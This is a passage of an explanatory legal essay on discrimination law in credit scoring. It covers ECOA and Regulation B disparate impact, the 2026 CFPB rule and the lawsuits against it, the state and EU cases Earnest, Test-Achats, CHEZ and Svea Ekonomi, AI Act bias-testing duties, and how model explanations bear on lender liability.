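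For decades, Regulation B applied the same idea to credit. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* reproduces the old commentary, which amounts to three questions:

1. Does the practice have a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group?
2. If so, does it meet a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, could the lender meet that need as well in a way that has less disparate effects?

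Suppose a lender requires an income of at least $40,000, and 70% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants meet that requirement. If people with lower incomes default much more often, the lender has a business need for a test like this. But suppose a limit on debt payments as a share of income predicts default equally well, and 70% of men and 65% of women meet it. That limit is a less discriminatory alternative, so the lender should use it instead.

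### The exception for age

Age is the one protected characteristic for which ECOA has an explicit exception for scoring systems. A lender may give points for age if its system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". Under Regulation B, this means that the lender has based the system on data about past applicants, validated it by accepted statistical methods and revalidates it periodically. The lender may not assign a negative value to being 62 or older. In this invented example, the second column shows the points that borrowers' repayment records would justify:

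| Age | Points justified by repayment | Points the lender may give |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 to 44 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 to 61 | 20 | 20 |
| 62 and over | 14 | 20 or more |

The lender must treat applicants aged 62 and over at least as favourably as the most favoured younger group. If their repayment records justified 25 points, the lender would have to give them 25.

The commentary also allows separate scorecards by age. A lender may use one card for people in their twenties and another for everyone older. Because the second card covers a wide age range, using it does not count as scoring the age of older applicants. If people over 62 were on a card with a narrow age range, the lender would have to make sure that their age did not count against them. A lender can therefore correct an over-generalised rule for young borrowers by giving them their own scorecard, but it cannot do the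 same for women or people of a particular national origin.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April, removed disparate impact from Regulation B with effect from 21 July. Under the rule, ECOA does not prohibit neutral practices on the basis of their effects. It still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics, but only if someone "designed or applied" them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on those characteristics. A lender that deducts points for certain postcodes to avoid Black borrowers still breaks the law, but it is probably not illegal for a lender to use a machine-learning model that combines several features into a proxy for race if nobody intended it to.

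The CFPB bases its main argument on ECOA's wording. When the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws, it has looked for language about the results of an action. For example, employment law covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA makes it illegal only to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, which the CFPB reads as referring to intent.

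Critics reply that the Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself. They also cite *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, including its section on home lending. This precedent is difficult for the CFPB because that section bans conduct similar to what ECOA bans, in similar words, and neither law mentions effects.

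The CFPB answers that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, including the one for age, excuse only what would otherwise be disparate treatment. The difference is real, but the CFPB acknowledges in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after the original ban, so it is weak evidence of what the ban originally meant.

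The two sides also disagree about how much weight to give the law's history. A 1976 Senate report said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices, citing *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB says such a report cannot add what the statute's text leaves out. Some supporters of the new rule add that Congress had written the key words two years before the report. But Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976, which makes the report more relevant than that objection suggests. Critics also point out that Congress declined to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination.

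Four federal appeals courts have considered whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Two assumed that it does without deciding the point, and two found that it does but did not analyse the statute's text. The Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds.

The CFPB's other arguments are about policy and the Constitution. It fears that lenders who could be liable for disparities will consider race when designing their policies, or avoid new models that could expand access to credit. In National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the plaintiffs object that the CFPB gave no example of racial balancing from the five decades in which lenders faced claims over disparities. They say lenders instead changed their policies on, for example, non-taxable income and criminal records, which helped all borrowers whom the old policies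 had needlessly excluded.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it. Some commenters argued that disparate-impact claims matter most for automated models, where intent is especially hard to prove. The CFPB replied that such claims could make it harder to use AI to expand access to credit, and that in any case Congress had chosen to leave unintended effects outside the law.

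### Lawsuits and federal enforcement

The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two companies that test lending models for bias sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the parties have until 12 January 2027 to file their arguments. The blog predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

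A second lawsuit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October. The plaintiffs were the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a statement from one of the organisations representing them. Neither case had produced a ruling on the rule by early December 2026, so the rule remained in force.

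Other federal agencies have also stopped looking for disparate impact. The FDIC removed it from its consumer compliance examination manual in August 2025, according to a bankers' association notice, *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (OBA, 2025). Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, has stopped too.

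The reasons in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* go further than the CFPB's. According to the FTC, almost any policy affects groups differently, so a business can reliably avoid liability only by balancing its outcomes by race. This argument leaves out the second question in the old test, which let a lender defend a disparity by showing a business need. The FTC replies that this defence gives little protection in practice. The FTC will continue to bring disparate-treatment cases under ECOA.

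### What still applies to American lenders

Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Act covers loans for buying, improving or maintaining a home and loans secured on one. It protects people on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and family status, but not age or marital status. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed repealing its own regulation on disparate impact. NCLC argues that such claims would remain available because the Supreme Court based them on the statute rather than the regulation.

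A borrower can still sue under ECOA over a credit card, car loan or personal loan, but she would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts have to decide what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency. Suing under state law may be easier. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that practices with a disparate impact may break state law.

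Massachusetts had already used its law against a scoring model. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million to settle claims by the attorney general. She alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing student loans put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at the college an applicant had attended. She also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement also required Earnest to set up testing and internal controls for its models. No court ruled on the allegations.

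A college's default rate, like a postcode, describes other people who share something with the applicant. It may predict repayment, perhaps because graduates of some colleges earn less. But a borrower with a good income and no missed payments would lose points because other people from her college defaulted.

California requires regular examinations of lenders under a bill that became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' record of the bill's progress, *AB 801* (2026). The state's financial regulator must examine the banks, credit unions and mortgage companies it supervises for compliance with discrimination law at least once every four years. The examinations cover only mortgage lending. The regulator may share its findings only with the lender, law enforcement and other regulators, so an applicant who suspects that a model treats her group unfairly cannot read them.

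### European equality law

EU law prohibits direct discrimination, which is similar to disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact. Directive 2004/113 applies both prohibitions to sex in access to goods and services, including credit, and Directive 2000/43 does the same for racial or ethnic origin. A neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it.

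Accurate statistics do not generally justify treating men and women differently. The directive on sex discrimination originally let countries allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if they had reliable data on the difference in risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception. The case was about insurance, but a lender that gave women extra points because women repay more often would be making a similar argument. Banning the use of sex in scoring can disadvantage the group with the better repayment record, as the evidence on unisex scoring suggested for women.

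*CHEZ* (2015) is relevant to scoring by postcode. A Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, but put them at an accessible height elsewhere. The Court held that this could be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to ethnic origin, and could still be indirect discrimination if not. The woman who complained was not Roma, but she ran a shop in the district and suffered the same disadvantage. By the same reasoning, a majority-group applicant who lost points for living in a minority neighbourhood might have a claim.

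No EU directive bans age discrimination in goods and services generally. But the Consumer Credit Directive prohibits conditions for getting a loan that discriminate on any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age and language. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them.

### The Svea Ekonomi case

In 2015 a Finnish man applied to the lender Svea Ekonomi for credit to buy building materials online. The company refused after scoring him on his sex, first language, age and place of residence. It did not examine his income or finances, and he had no record of payment defaults. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, because of the groups' past default rates. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or his first language had been Swedish.

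Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in March 2018 that this was discrimination. It ordered the company to stop the practice or pay a fine of €100,000. The tribunal held that statistics about other people could not replace an assessment of the man's own ability to repay. But every credit score relies on such statistics, so this reasoning cannot rule out all use of them.

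The decisive evidence came from changing one entry in his file and checking whether the decision changed. This was easy to do because the score used both sex and language as inputs. If the company had instead used his shopping history, from which his sex could be inferred, changing the entry for sex would have had no effect.

### Bias testing under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting financial fraud. A developer of such a system must check its training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to prevent them. The technical documentation must include the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the lender intends to use it. This could reveal that a scoring rule fitted to all customers together misjudges a minority, if the developer measures accuracy for that minority.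 Lenders must also assess the system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before using it.

To test for ethnic bias, a developer needs to know or estimate people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, may not share it, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The law does not treat sex and age as sensitive, so testing for differences by sex or age does not need this exception.

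The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would postpone the high-risk rules, including these duties, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. It would also let lenders, and developers of systems that are not high-risk, use sensitive data to test for bias. The directives on sex and ethnic origin apply regardless of any postponement.

### What a subgroup explanation can prove

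The table shows how these laws apply to the four cases. The middle column covers the Fair Housing Act and state laws that recognise disparate impact, and the last column covers sex and ethnic origin.

| Case | ECOA under the 2026 rule | US laws with disparate impact | EU equality law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected characteristic as an input | Illegal, with an exception for age | Illegal | Illegal |
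| Proxy | Illegal if intentional | Illegal if intentional or not justified | Illegal if intentional or not justified |
| Neutral feature with different effects | Legal unless intentional | Depends on justification and alternatives | Depends on justification |
| Pooled rule that misjudges a minority | Legal unless intentional | Depends on justification and alternatives | Depends on justification |

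A model's list of inputs is usually enough to prove that a protected characteristic is one of them. An explanation can also show how much that characteristic affects the scores. The simplest way to measure this is to change only that entry in each applicant's file and run the model again.

A subgroup explanation can show that a proxy feature lowers one group's scores, but not why the lender chose it. It helps to check whether the feature predicts default within each group. If a postcode predicts default across all borrowers but not within either group, it helps the model only as a substitute for group membership, as in the earlier example of triangulation. This pattern is strong evidence that the postcode is a proxy, but proving intention would also require evidence about the lender, such as emails or a decision to keep the postcode after learning that it had no other predictive value.

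In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination requires acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A lender that discovers a disparity and keeps the feature because it predicts default well would probably be acting in spite of the harm.

When a neutral feature affects groups differently, an explanation of the model can help either the lender or the plaintiff. In the boosted-tree example, the lender could use individual curves to rebut a claim of disparate treatment, by showing that the penalty depends on the length of the credit record rather than on group membership. A plaintiff could use a decomposition of the approval gap to show that the same penalty causes much of the disparity, which is the first step of a disparate-impact claim.

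An explanation of the model may not reveal that a pooled rule misjudges a minority, so the evidence has to come from repayment data. A plaintiff could show, for example, that recent immigrants with two new accounts default less often than the rule predicts. A lender could justify the penalty for new accounts by showing that it is accurate for borrowers as a whole. The plaintiff's best reply would be to show that another model predicts default at least as well without this error.

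The law is unsettled on whether statistics like these could prove disparate treatment on their own. Some lenders asked the CFPB to declare that a statistical imbalance is not enough, but the agency left the question to the courts.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can look for a better model before anyone sues. A decomposition of the approval gap shows which features to examine first. The lender can then train alternatives that change how the model uses those features and compare them on new applicants. Here are some invented results for the boosted-tree model, with the minority's approval rate divided by the majority's in the last column:

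| Model | AUC | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.790 | 0.70 |
| Same penalty for short and long records | 0.788 | 0.76 |
| New accounts removed | 0.765 | 0.78 |
| Rent payments added | 0.795 | 0.80 |

Adding rent payments is clearly the best option, provided that the lender can get the data at a reasonable cost. If it can't, using the same penalty for everyone closes part of the gap with a tiny loss of accuracy. It is harder to argue that removing new accounts altogether meets the lender's needs equally well. The old commentary set no figure for how much accuracy a lender must give up. In Alcarva's experiment, reweighing narrowed the gap considerably with a small loss of accuracy, and lawyers could argue about whether that model served the lender "as well".

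Explanations are only a starting point for this search. In the tests by Blattner, Stark and colleagues, automated searches worked better than dropping the features behind a disparity. Explanations may be more useful afterwards, to check that the new model has not replaced one proxy with another.

Some lenders worry that the search itself could count as disparate treatment, since they would be choosing a model partly for its effects on protected groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test,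 how to design it to be fair to people of all races. A lender that compares models before using any of them is closer to an employer designing a test. Still, *Ricci* was an employment case, and the Court assumed that employers could be liable for disparate impact. The CFPB now denies that lenders can be liable for it under ECOA.

### Why lenders may hesitate

The 2026 rule did not settle these worries. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined because the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The National Fair Housing Alliance says industry comments suggest that some lenders fear the CFPB would treat voluntary efforts to reduce disparities as illegal discrimination. The two testing companies in the lawsuit say they have already lost work because of the rule.

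The FTC now also objects to the standard method of estimating race, calling its use of surnames and addresses "dodgy" and citing criticism of its high error rates for minorities. The earlier example of misclassified applicants showed that these errors are real, but they are a reason to report the uncertainty of a result rather than to avoid testing.

A written explanation can also become evidence against the lender. ECOA protects the results of some voluntary self-tests from disclosure if the lender corrects the problems it finds. Regulation B limits this protection to tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as applicants. A subgroup explanation calculated from existing application files would not qualify. A lender can ask its lawyers to commission the analysis, which may make it confidential as legal advice, but this also makes the analysis harder for the people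 who build the model to use.

Avoiding the analysis is also risky, because the allegations against Earnest included a failure to test. ECOA protects a lender that acts in good faith on an official CFPB rule, even if a court later overturns the rule. A lender that stopped testing its personal loans in 2026 might therefore have a defence under ECOA, but that defence would not cover claims under state law or, for mortgages, the Fair Housing Act.
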